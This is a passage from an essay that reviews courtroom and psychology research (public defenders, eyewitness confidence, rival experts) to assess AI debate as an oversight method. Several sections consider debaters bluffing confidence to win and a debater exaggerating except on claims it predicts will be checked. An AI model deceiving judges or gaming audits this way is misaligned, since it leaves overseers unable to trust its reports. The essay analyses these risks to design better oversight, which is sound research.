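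San Francisco provides the closest comparison of lawyers working with the same evidence. When police arrest several people over one incident, the public defender's office normally represents only one of them, to avoid a conflict of interest, and appointed private lawyers represent the rest. In *Make or Buy?* (2022), Shem-Tov compared 7,164 such co-defendants. Public defenders' clients were 3.9 percentage points (6.4%) less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their prison terms were about 10% shorter.

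The assignment in San Francisco isn't strictly random, since a public defender has about an hour to read the papers and choose a client. The head of the office said it tried to take the defendant in the most trouble, while the bar association suspected it of taking the easiest case. Shem-Tov found no sign of either practice in the defendants' charges or records. Pay is a less likely explanation than in Philadelphia, because California's guidelines call for similar pay for both kinds of lawyer. The public defenders were actually much less experienced, with a median of about 6 years compared with 22 for the other lawyers.

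Effort may explain some of the difference between lawyers. In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) found that the same lawyers in one large Texas jurisdiction did worse for clients the court assigned to them than for clients who hired them. They attribute most of the overall gap between assigned and hired lawyers to this and to differences between the cases, and less to courts ending up with bad lawyers. Clients were not randomly assigned, so unmeasured differences between the cases might still matter. Lee found that lawyers paid a flat fee spent 11% fewer hours on their cases and were 36% more likely to settle on the day they first met the client.

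Kalven and Zeisel had only weak evidence for their view that unequal lawyers were a minor cause of disagreement between judge and jury. As Farrell and Givelber note, Kalven and Zeisel based their explanations solely on what the judges wrote about each case. A judge can report that one lawyer was much better than the other, but can't know what the same jury would have done if the lawyers had been equally good.

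### Did the lawyers fool anybody?

These results show that lawyers affect outcomes, but most of the outcomes were not verdicts. Far fewer than 5% of the felony cases in Las Vegas went to trial. In Philadelphia, more than a quarter of the defendants pleaded guilty and about a quarter had a trial without a jury. A lawyer who persuades a prosecutor to accept a plea to a lesser charge changes the result without a judge or jury weighing the two sides.

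Plea bargaining probably explains much of the Philadelphia result. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders were better at convincing clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial but won few extra acquittals. Philadelphia's fees rewarded trials, and one lawyer there said that persuading a client and the client's family to accept a plea could take hours. But a high rate of guilty pleas isn't always a sign of good work. Lee found that flat fees led to more of them, apparently because the lawyers put in less effort.

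There is some indirect evidence about trials. Using the original assignments, I calculate nothing more complicated than the share convicted among those who did not plead guilty:

- appointed lawyers: (80.1 − 28.1) ÷ 71.9, or about 72%
- public defenders: (79.2 − 38.4) ÷ 61.6, or about 66%

Public defenders' clients who did not plead guilty therefore fared somewhat better. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders may have argued better or been better at choosing which cases to fight. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because nobody assigned defendants to trials at random.

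When a better lawyer changes a jury's verdict, the jury may be right to decide differently. An investigator may find a witness who confirms an alibi, or an expert may show that a forensic test was unreliable. A juror who responds to such evidence is showing sensitivity. If an unprepared lawyer never finds it, a juror who convicts has made an understandable mistake. The San Francisco co-defendants were accused in the same incident and usually had the same judge, but their lawyers could still uncover different facts about each of them.

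The lawyer effect proves that some outcomes are wrong. Suppose the Philadelphia estimate is correct, so that about 56 of every 100 defendants are convicted of murder with appointed lawyers and 45 with public defenders. At least 11 of them would get a different result with the other type of lawyer, and since they did the same things in either case, one of the two results must be wrong. But the verdicts alone can't show whether the better lawyers were keeping people who were not guilty of murder from being convicted of it or helping murderers escape conviction.

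### Delivery without new evidence

Experiments on speech style remove one of these difficulties by keeping the evidence the same. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (1978), Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr gave students the same testimony in two styles. In the "powerless" version, the witness hedged, hesitated and padded the answers with words such as "very". In the "powerful" version, the witness answered more directly. Students found the direct witness more credible.

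The witness's manner made the difference here, since the facts did not change. But the experiment is not a close test of skilled wrong arguments, because it varied the speech of a witness rather than a lawyer, and neither version was false. Hesitation can also be a useful clue, because people who are unsure of what they saw often hesitate. Jurors go wrong by relying on it when a witness has been coached not to hesitate, or when a truthful witness normally speaks that way.

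To show that jurors yield to skilled wrong arguments, a researcher would need cases with a known correct verdict, a separate rating of each lawyer's skill, and random assignment of lawyers to the true or false side. Both sides would also need the same evidence, and jurors would have to reach a verdict, with no plea bargain available. The premise would fail outright only if the better lawyer won more than half the time when arguing for the false side. The study should also vary the gap in skill between the lawyers, since jurors might resist a slightly better lawyer but not a far better one.

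### When one model argues both sides

AI debaters are usually copies of one model, so neither is better paid, more experienced or less busy than the other. Debate therefore has an easily obtained advantage over a trial, because it largely removes the inequalities that seem to have mattered in Philadelphia.

Evenly matched lawyers can still both be badly prepared. If two appointed lawyers have no time to investigate, the jury will learn little from them. For AI debaters, the equivalent of time to investigate is computing time and access to documents. Giving both sides more of these should help the judge if the side with the true answer gains more. There is some reason to expect this, because an innocent defendant's lawyer has a real alibi to look for. But a debater with a false answer can also use the extra resources to collect accurate but misleading facts.

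When the same model argues both sides, one answer can still be easier to argue than the other. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant then decides whether to switch to the remaining door. One debater says switching makes no difference, because two doors are left and the prize is behind one of them. That is false, but it sounds obvious and takes only a sentence to say. The opponent has to explain that the first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, and that the host's action doesn't change this, so switching wins two times in three.

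In the Monty Hall problem, a good debater might defend the true answer by asking the judge to imagine a hundred doors, of which the host opens 98. Most people then find it easier to see why they should switch. Some questions have no such argument, and the model doesn't always find one that exists. If the model defending the true answer doesn't find it, the judge isn't helped by the fact that the opponent is an equally able copy.

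Making the debaters swap sides won't solve this. Swapping cancels out differences between the debaters, such as one being more fluent, but the obvious-sounding answer remains just as easy to defend whoever argues for it. In the earlier model, the skill gap is zero, but the truth advantage on that question may be negative. Researchers can detect the problem by sorting test questions by how plausible the false answer sounds to judges before the debate, and reporting results separately for the questions where it sounds most plausible.

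The Philadelphia public defenders also seem to have used their skill for something other than persuading judges: they were good at recognising weak cases and advising clients not to fight them. A debater can't drop a false answer that an experimenter has assigned to it. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers and even agree, so a model could in principle use its skill to abandon a bad position, as long as its training doesn't reward it more for defending that position.

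## Whether confidence and credentials mislead jurors

A debater can sound sure of a false answer, so AI debate needs a judge who does not treat confidence as proof of accuracy. Jurors face the same problem with witnesses. Researchers have studied it mainly with eyewitnesses who identify a defendant, because staged crimes and DNA tests can reveal which of them were wrong.

A 16-year-old victim of a sexual assault told the jury at Uriah Courtney's trial that she was sure he was her attacker and would never forget what he looked like. A driver who had passed by was just as certain. But the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) recounts that when police first showed the victim Courtney's photograph among others, she called it the "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA from her clothing excluded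 him and pointed to a man who lived near the scene.

### How much confidence moves jurors

*Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt* (Slane and Dodson, 2022) combined 35 studies of mock jurors and eyewitnesses. When witnesses were more confident, jurors gave more guilty verdicts, rated guilt higher and were more inclined to believe the identification was accurate. The effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, which Slane and Dodson call modest. As a rough guide, if 50% of jurors would convict after hearing a hesitant witness, effects of this size mean that 58% to 64% would convict after hearing a confident one.

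Whether jurors are wrong to trust a confident witness depends on how well confidence indicates accuracy. Slane and Dodson found no difference in persuasiveness between confidence expressed at trial and at the original identification, or between confidence expressed as a number and in words. They had expected confidence to persuade more at trial and as a number. Jurors ought to care about the timing, because a witness can become surer between the identification and the trial without learning anything new about the culprit's face.

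Jurors also seem to neglect better clues to a witness's accuracy. Cutler, Penrod and Dexter (1990) showed mock jurors a filmed robbery trial and varied ten features of the crime and the identification, including whether the robber wore a disguise, whether the witness saw a gun, and how much time passed before the identification. Such conditions affect how often witnesses are right, but they had little influence on the jurors, who relied much more on how sure the witness claimed to be. Hicks's participants, described earlier, noticed and remembered the viewing conditions, so jurors may have less trouble spotting these clues than using them to reach a verdict.

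In the US survey reported in *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 37.1% of respondents agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict. All 16 experts who considered the same statement disagreed.

### When a confident eyewitness is usually right

In a photo lineup, police show the witness a picture of the suspect among pictures of fillers, people who fit the description but whom police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that confidence is a good guide to accuracy the first time police test a witness's memory, if they follow five rules:

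- The lineup has only one suspect and at least five fillers.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- Police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness says immediately how sure he or she is.

The police in Courtney's case broke at least two of these rules. The witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and the officer knew which photograph was the suspect's.

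Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed an experiment in which 6,230 people viewed a culprit from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet and then saw a lineup. When participants picked the suspect and rated their confidence at 90 or more out of 100, the suspect was the culprit about 97% of the time. At a confidence of 60 or less, the figure was about 79%, calculated from the published counts. Wixted and Mickes compared these results with a Houston police study of real robbery witnesses. Because nobody knew for certain which suspects in that study were guilty, they estimated accuracy with a statistical model, and again got about 97% at high confidence.

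Both 97% figures assume that half of all lineups contain the culprit. The model's estimate for Houston was 35%, which by Bayes' theorem would reduce the 97% to about 95%.

More importantly, the 97% figure covers only the occasions when a witness picked the suspect, not a filler. If a confident witness picks a filler, police know at once that the witness is wrong, and nobody goes on trial because of it. With those errors included, confident laboratory participants picked the right face 933 times out of 1,148, or 81%. AI debate has no fillers to expose confident mistakes automatically, so 81% is probably the more relevant figure.

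Most people who get a poor view of a culprit seem to know it, and seem less willing to claim certainty as a result. Participants made more than 400 confident identifications of a suspect at 10 feet but only 33 at 210 feet, and 89% of those 33 were correct.

Other experiments are less reassuring. Wixted and Mickes discuss one in which only 63% of 19 confident identifications from 20 metres were right, though they think the sample is too small to support a strong conclusion. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* tested children and adults with more realistic footage and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

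### How feedback inflates confidence

After a witness picks someone, an officer may say, "Good, you identified the suspect." The remark contains no information about the culprit's face, so it cannot make the identification more accurate. But Wixted and Wells cite a meta-analysis in which remarks like this raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation, and that of accurate witnesses by less.

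This makes confidence a worse clue as well as a higher number. Suppose that on a 100-point scale, mistaken witnesses average 50 and accurate ones 75, and one standard deviation is 20 points. Praise raises the mistaken witnesses to 70. If it raises the accurate ones by only 8 points, to 83, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 25 points to 13. (Apart from the effect of one standard deviation, these numbers are invented.)

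Feedback also changes how witnesses remember their own doubts. Witnesses in the experiments are usually asked how confident they were at the time of the identification, before any feedback, and those who received it recall having been surer than they were. They also report having had a better view and paid closer attention. Most say that the feedback did not influence them, but in one experiment those who said so were just as influenced as those who said it had.

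When Jennifer Thompson first picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Police reassured her afterwards, and her testimony helped convict him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out the photograph. If a lawyer asked such a witness how confident she had been originally, she could sincerely give a wrong answer. Wixted and Wells note that even preparing for cross-examination tends to make witnesses more confident.

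### What exonerations can and cannot settle

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States and found trial records for 161 cases with a mistaken eyewitness. Almost all of those witnesses were sure in court. About 90 of the records contained some information about the first identification. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Wixted places great weight on the fact that none of the witnesses in those records had been confident at first.

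Garrett himself disputes that reading. He, Berkowitz and their colleagues explain that most of the information comes from what people said at trial, often years later. In 34 cases, witnesses testified that they had initially been uncertain. In 64, they had first picked somebody else or nobody, and in 15 they had said they never saw the attacker's face (some cases fall into more than one group). Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

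The objection is weaker for the 34 cases where witnesses admitted to early doubts. Feedback makes people remember being more confident than they were, so a witness who still recalls being unsure probably was. The objection is much stronger for the about 70 trials with no information on early doubts, where the first identification may have been hesitant or certain.

Wixted's larger analysis, published in 2025, covered more than 900 exonerations. BBC Science Focus reports that his team found accounts of the first identification in 208 of them. In 18, the witness had confidently picked the innocent suspect. In the other 190 (91%), the witness had rejected the lineup, chosen a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly. However, these figures cover less than a quarter of the exonerations.

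Like other lists of exonerations, this one includes only mistakes, so it cannot show how often confident witnesses are right. If confident witnesses made 9 of 100 mistaken identifications and 60 of 100 correct ones, they would be right in 60 of 69 cases, or 87%. If they made only 20 of the correct ones, the figure would be 69%. Exonerations may also over-represent hesitant witnesses, because early doubts can help overturn a conviction. Wixted has counted five cases in which such doubts helped.

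Berkowitz and colleagues also doubt that the first lineup is always the first test of a witness's memory of the suspect. A victim may already have seen the suspect's face in a newspaper or on Facebook. Of 703 exonerated people whose convictions rested partly on mistaken eyewitnesses, 321 had become suspects because of an eyewitness's memory, for instance after a victim drove past a stranger and thought she recognised him.

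The disagreement is only about how far to trust a witness who was sure from the start. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that hesitation at the first identification is a warning sign and that confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy. In a recent survey that BBC Science Focus describes, 90% of memory experts agreed that confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and record it immediately.

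Jurors can reasonably pay attention to a witness's confidence, but they usually hear it after it has become much less informative. *The science of human memory versus the federal rules of evidence* (2026) argues that American evidence rules make this worse by giving priority to what a witness says under oath at trial, effectively the last memory test, over what the witness said at the first test.

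### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Jurors become more sceptical of a witness's confidence if they learn it was misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In the second, according to The Psychologist, one confident and one unconfident witness gave evidence about a car accident. The students at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

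The students seem to have been judging calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated witness who claims to be 80% sure of many things is correct on about 80% of them. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found something similar when participants chose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Whom the participants believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

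This is encouraging for AI debate, because an opponent has an incentive to look for a debater's confident mistakes. But the students learned that the witnesses had made a mistake. In a debate, if the debater denies a mistake that the opponent alleges, a weak judge may be unable to tell who is right. A dishonest opponent could also discredit an honest debater by pointing to something that merely looks like an error.

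One error is weak evidence of bad calibration. Suppose a debater makes ten independent claims and is 90% sure of each. Even if the debater is perfectly calibrated, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A judge who stops trusting anyone after one confident error will therefore often reject a well-calibrated debater. To assess calibration, the judge needs a longer record than one debate can provide.

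### Credentials and complicated testimony

Expert witnesses give jurors another cue, their qualifications. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a filmed civil trial over whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused a plaintiff's illness. Two scientists testified. The researchers made four versions of the trial by varying the strength of the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony.

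Cooper and colleagues found that the jurors relied mostly on the content of the testimony when it was fairly simple, and the expert's credentials made little difference. The better-qualified expert was more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex. This result is fragile because only 13 or 14 people saw each version, but it fits the idea that people turn to other cues when they can't follow an argument.

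Relying on credentials isn't necessarily irrational. If better-qualified experts are right more often, a juror who cannot follow the chemistry may do well to trust the more qualified one. But when both sides can hire eminent experts, credentials no longer help the juror tell which one is right.

When two copies of one model debate, neither should have better credentials than the other. But a weak judge will often find the arguments hard to follow, and jurors in Cooper and colleagues' study looked beyond the content when they had that difficulty. The judge may then rely on how confident or technical a debater sounds. A scientist's credentials take a career to earn, but a model can easily sound confident or technical while arguing for either answer.

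### Making a debater's confidence informative

The eyewitness research gives some reason for caution about Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state how sure they are of each point. Training a debater is like praising a witness over many thousands of verdicts, because the debater is rewarded when the judge agrees with it, whether or not it is right. If judges favour certainty, training will teach debaters to express it. Training has already influenced even a debater's first statement, whereas an eyewitness's first statement can be valuable because nobody has influenced it yet.

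Recording a debater's confidence early still helps, because debaters who give a probability before seeing their opponent's reply cannot later pretend to have been less sure of a point that the opponent refuted. But the judge can learn something from that probability only if somebody checks such numbers against the truth and rewards the debater accordingly. Slane and Dodson found that numbers and words persuade jurors about equally, so asking for percentages probably won't make a judge more careful, though it does give researchers something they can score.

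A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities so that people get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. One common version uses squared errors. If a debater gives a claim probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. Suppose the debater really thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
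|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.273 |

The expected penalty for saying 95% is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.273. Saying 70% lowers it to 0.21, the lowest possible. In general, a debater who believes p but says q raises the expected penalty by (q − p)², so small exaggerations add little and large ones add a lot.

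Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, 1 − q for a true claim and q for a false one, a debater who was 70% sure would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so training with that penalty would encourage bluffing.

Even a proper scoring rule can fail if the debater also gains from winning. In the example, saying 95% instead of 70% lowers the debater's expected score by about 0.06. If a win is worth one point and sounding surer raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, exaggerating adds 0.10 on average, which is more than the penalty. Researchers could increase the penalty, or they could hide the stated figure from the judge and show how often the debater's past claims at that level were true. For example, the judge would see 70% if only 70% of the debater's past "95%" claims were true.

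The harder problem is finding correct answers to score confidence against, since AI debate is meant for questions whose answers supervisors can't look up. If confidence were scored against the judge's verdict instead, a debater who knows that a claim is false but expects the judge to accept it 80% of the time would get the best score by saying 80%.

Researchers would therefore need to include questions with known answers, or pick some debates at random and have experts investigate them at length afterwards. The random choice matters because a debater that could predict which claims experts would check could be honest about those and exaggerate the rest. Even then, a debater that is well calibrated on questions with known answers may be overconfident on harder ones.

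## Whether rival experts who know the answer lead jurors to it

Jurors who can't follow an expert's argument may rely on the expert's confidence and credentials instead, but a trial, like an AI debate, often includes a second expert who disagrees with the first. Economists have worked out when hearing both sides should be enough for a naive decision-maker to reach the correct answer, and two political scientists have tested this with experts who had seen that answer.

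### Why opposed parties might bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who try to influence a decision by supplying verifiable information. A party may hold back a fact but can't invent one. Suppose a company has ten test results on whether its chemical is toxic, and six of them are bad. If only the company speaks, it shows the four good ones. A sophisticated fact-finder who knows that ten tests exist will assume the other six are bad, but a naive one will see four good results and find for the company. If the victims' lawyer has the same ten results, the lawyer will show the other six, so even the naive fact-finder will see all ten.

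Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to know the subject and see through the parties' motives. Without enough opposition, competition does not generally protect a naive decision-maker. In the example, if both sides had relied on the same careless laboratory, neither would want to mention its carelessness.

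Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a similar result for a jury that is biased as well as naive. Their jury brings prior beliefs into court and treats the evidence as a random sample, even though each side selected what to show. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified example shows how the bias in each side's selective evidence can cancel out. Suppose 60% of all possible tests would favour the plaintiff, and each side runs 100 tests and shows only the ones that help it. The plaintiff shows 60 results and the defendant 40. A jury that treats these as a random sample correctly concludes that 60% of tests favour the plaintiff. But if the defendant can afford only 20 tests, it has just 8 results to show, and the jury sees 60 out of 68 favouring the plaintiff,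 or 88%.

Real jurors may also handle statistics worse than this imaginary jury. Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave students two fallacious arguments about the statistical evidence against a criminal suspect, and most missed the error in at least one.

The theoretical case for competition therefore needs opposed interests, evidence available to both sides, and disclosures that the fact-finder can check. AI debate has opposed interests by design, and two copies of one model have roughly equal access to the evidence, except when one builds an argument whose flaw the other can't find. But debaters can lie. If both sides could lie in the chemical case, the victims' lawyer would say that six tests were bad, the company would say that none were, and the naive fact-finder would learn only that they disagree.

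### When lying is possible but costly

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without effort or risk and that nobody can verify. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) compares cheap talk with verifiable evidence when two fully informed parties want opposite decisions. Their cheap talk conveys nothing, while verifiable evidence reveals everything. Vaccari's own model covers the intermediate case, in which a party can lie but a bigger lie carries a greater burden, such as effort or damage to its reputation.

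Suppose a score above zero means that a witness's side deserves to win. The witness gains four points from a favourable verdict and loses one point for every unit of exaggeration, so exaggerating by more than four units never benefits the witness. A judge who hears the witness claim a score of 6 can conclude that the true score is at least 2, whatever the other side says. A claim of 3 is less useful, because the true score might be as low as −1.

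In the most plausible outcome of Vaccari's model, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When the two reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one party is lying but can't always tell which, so some lies succeed. If the parties are evenly matched, the decision-maker does best to side with whoever makes the more extreme claim, because that claim would have been harder to make up. This rule would work very badly for a debate judge if debaters could exaggerate as easily as they could tell the truth.

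Costs can also keep parties from testifying. In Emons and Fluet's (2009) model, at most one party testifies. A party does so if the evidence is strongly in its favour, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. The arbiter can therefore learn from silence, as a judge could in an AI debate where a debater was allowed to decline to defend an answer.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask whether a decision-maker gains from adding a second, opposed source, a comparison much like the one between consultancy and debate. The second source keeps the first in check but adds distortions of its own. A suspicious enough decision-maker can learn nearly everything from a single source and may be worse off with two. When Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same plausibility test to the possible outcomes in both cases, competition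 helps if the two sources are alike, and more generally if the added source has enough to lose by lying. They conclude that having several sources and holding them accountable are complements, which is a reason to doubt that an opponent alone is enough.

### Experts who had seen the answer

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports the courtroom experiment that most resembles AI debate. Its 324 participants, all taking undergraduate classes, answered math problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. They had 60 seconds per problem to choose between two answers or leave it blank. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

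A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two participants at random for each problem, showed them the correct answer and had each tell the others an answer. The friendly expert gained 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The hostile expert had the opposite incentives. Everybody knew there was one of each, but not which was which. The experts sat behind partitions, and new ones took over for the next problem, so nobody could judge them by their voices or past honesty.

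Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules in three ways. They fined experts $1, $5 or $15 for naming the wrong answer. They checked the experts' statements on either all or half of the problems, and silently replaced false ones with the truth before anyone heard them. Some of these checks also carried a fine of $1 or $2 for any expert caught lying. Finally, they let the experts exchange reasons over three turns each. The experts could pick from a list of good and bad reasons or write their own, and in some sessions they paid $1 per turn. The other participants then read the transcript and had 60 seconds to answer.

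Boudreau and McCubbins published estimated changes in percentage points instead of raw rates:

| Condition | Chance that an expert tells the truth, compared with competition alone | Chance of a correct answer, compared with no experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (borderline) |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
| Checks on half the problems | +5 (unclear) | +23 |
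| Same, with $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Same, with $2 fine if caught | +35 | +40 |
| Checks on every problem | +22 (unclear) | +54 |
| Same, with $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Same, with $2 fine | experts always told the truth | +60 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (unclear) | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 a turn | −5 (unclear) | +43 |

The 46-point rise implies that experts in plain competition told the truth at most about 54% of the time, since no probability can exceed 100%. We would expect about 50% if the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied.

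### What competition achieved by itself

Participants were influenced by two anonymous experts with opposite incentives, although in theory they should have ignored them. Boudreau and McCubbins think participants followed a simple rule of believing the experts when both named the same answer. The rule worked well because both experts lied on only two occasions. When both told the truth, participants were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. Competition had no statistically significant effect once Boudreau and McCubbins accounted separately for the occasions when both experts told the truth.

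They still conclude that competition by itself improves decisions. That conclusion is too generous for AI debate, because the clear improvement came when nobody defended the wrong answer. When the experts disagreed, participants seem to have gained little from hearing that one said "a" and the other "b".

Trusting an answer because both debaters agree on it would also be riskier with AI debaters. Boudreau and McCubbins showed both experts the correct answer, so the experts could agree on a falsehood only if both chose to lie. Two copies of one model can agree on one because they share a mistaken belief.

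### Fines, checks and reasons

Fines worked by making the experts more honest. The hostile expert gained a dollar for each participant who moved from the right answer to the wrong one, because a 50-cent loss became a 50-cent gain. With the usual 11 participants, a lie could earn at most $11, so a $15 fine made honesty the better choice whatever the others did. Lying was still profitable under a $5 fine if it misled more than five people, and under a $1 fine if it misled more than one. Yet the $1 fine increased honesty about as much as the $15 fine did.

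Boudreau and McCubbins point out that a lie is worthless on an easy problem because few people will fall for it, so even a small fine should deter it. This reasoning can't explain honesty on hard problems. Perhaps some students didn't work out how much they could gain by lying, or took the fine as a sign that lying was wrong. A model trained on millions of rewards would probably be harder to deter.

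Checks without fines made no clear difference to the experts' honesty, because if the experimenter replaced a hostile expert's lie, the expert was no worse off than if they had told the truth. The participants still did better under constant checks because the experimenter had corrected the statements they heard.

Even then, participants made mistakes. Afterwards, those who had distrusted statements that were certain to be true said they were bored, had slipped up or wanted to see what would happen. When Boudreau had earlier tested a single expert under constant checks and a $2 fine, participants answered only 83% of the problems correctly. So some human error will remain even if a debate protocol works perfectly.

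The exchange of reasons is the condition most like an AI debate. In it, the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile expert always lied, so every participant heard arguments for both a true answer and a false one. Participants were still about 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone, and did significantly better than those who heard the experts' answers without reasons. *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* describes a theoretical model with a similar pattern. Each expert offers good evidence if it supports his side and otherwise manufactures bad evidence. The experts therefore always contradict each other, but the judge always receives whatever good evidence exists.

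### Weaker participants and harder problems

An average improvement of 44 points might come mostly from people who could nearly solve the problems anyway. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, therefore split the participants by SAT mathematics score into weaker (450 to 660) and stronger (680 to 800) groups. They also classed a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group had solved it. The table gives estimated earnings in cents per problem.

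| Condition | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $5 fine | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Checks on half the problems | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Same, with $1 fine if caught | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
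| Same, with $2 fine if caught | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| Checks on every problem | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Same, with $1 fine | 37 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Same, with $2 fine | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Nobody could earn more than 50 cents, and the few higher figures come from the statistical model. Earnings of 12 cents mean that right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 24 per 100 problems, which is 62% correct if nobody left a blank.

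Competition between experts did not by itself help weaker participants, because they could not tell which expert was right. Participants who could solve the problem could also tell which expert was lying, but they had little need for an expert. The weaker group earned 7 cents, no better than the 9 cents that similar people earned without experts.

Fines and constant checks removed the need for mathematical skill. Participants only had to understand that the experts had good reason to be honest or that the experimenter would correct them, and a quiz before each session made sure participants understood this. Under the $15 fine, weaker participants earned 35 cents and stronger ones 36.

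Boudreau and McCubbins also say that the exchange of reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger participants, but this is doubtful. They count a gap as closed if it is not statistically significant. When reasons cost $1 a turn, the stronger group earned 11 cents more than the weaker one, almost the same as the 12-cent gap under competition alone. The estimates were too imprecise to tell 11 cents from zero. The data do support the claim that reasons helped weaker participants a good deal, raising their earnings from 7 cents to 24 or 27. But even the "weaker" group was not made up of very weak judges, since it included people who had scored better than 87% of test-takers nationwide.

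On hard problems, participants who read the experts' reasons earned 12 cents, while those who heard only the two answers earned 13. Exchanging reasons helped only on easy problems, where it raised earnings from 25 cents to 41 or 45. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons on hard problems were too difficult for most people to understand, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The lack of a visible benefit on hard problems is worrying because those are the problems AI debate is meant for.

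Arguments might still help with hard questions. The students were not skilled at explaining mathematics and had only three short turns, and the readers had only a minute. A good debater could narrow the dispute to one step that the judge can check, as in the example of counting primes.

The gap between hard and easy problems also remained under some of the fines. A hostile expert has more to gain from lying when people can't work out the answer, so a $5 fine should deter fewer lies on hard problems. A $15 fine leaves no reason to lie, yet participants were almost perfect on easy problems and did worse on hard ones. Some of them evidently still didn't trust the experts when they couldn't check the answer.

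The results for checks on half the problems are too erratic to explain. Participants lost 9 cents per hard problem with no fine, earned 43 cents with a $1 fine, and earned 14 cents with a $2 fine. Groups answered different selections of problems, which may account for some of this. Small differences between the other conditions should also be treated with caution.

### Passive judges and active ones

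In the experiments described so far, the decision-maker only listened. American and English judges are mostly passive too, but under the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in gathering evidence. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises several laboratory experiments that compare the two procedures.

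In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation makes people rely less on what they believed before the trial. Two people presented the facts in the adversarial version and one person in the inquisitorial version. Prejudice influenced the decision less when there were two presenters. This is encouraging for AI debate, given Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias. But the result is weak evidence about active judges, because presenting facts alone is very different from investigating a case as a judge.

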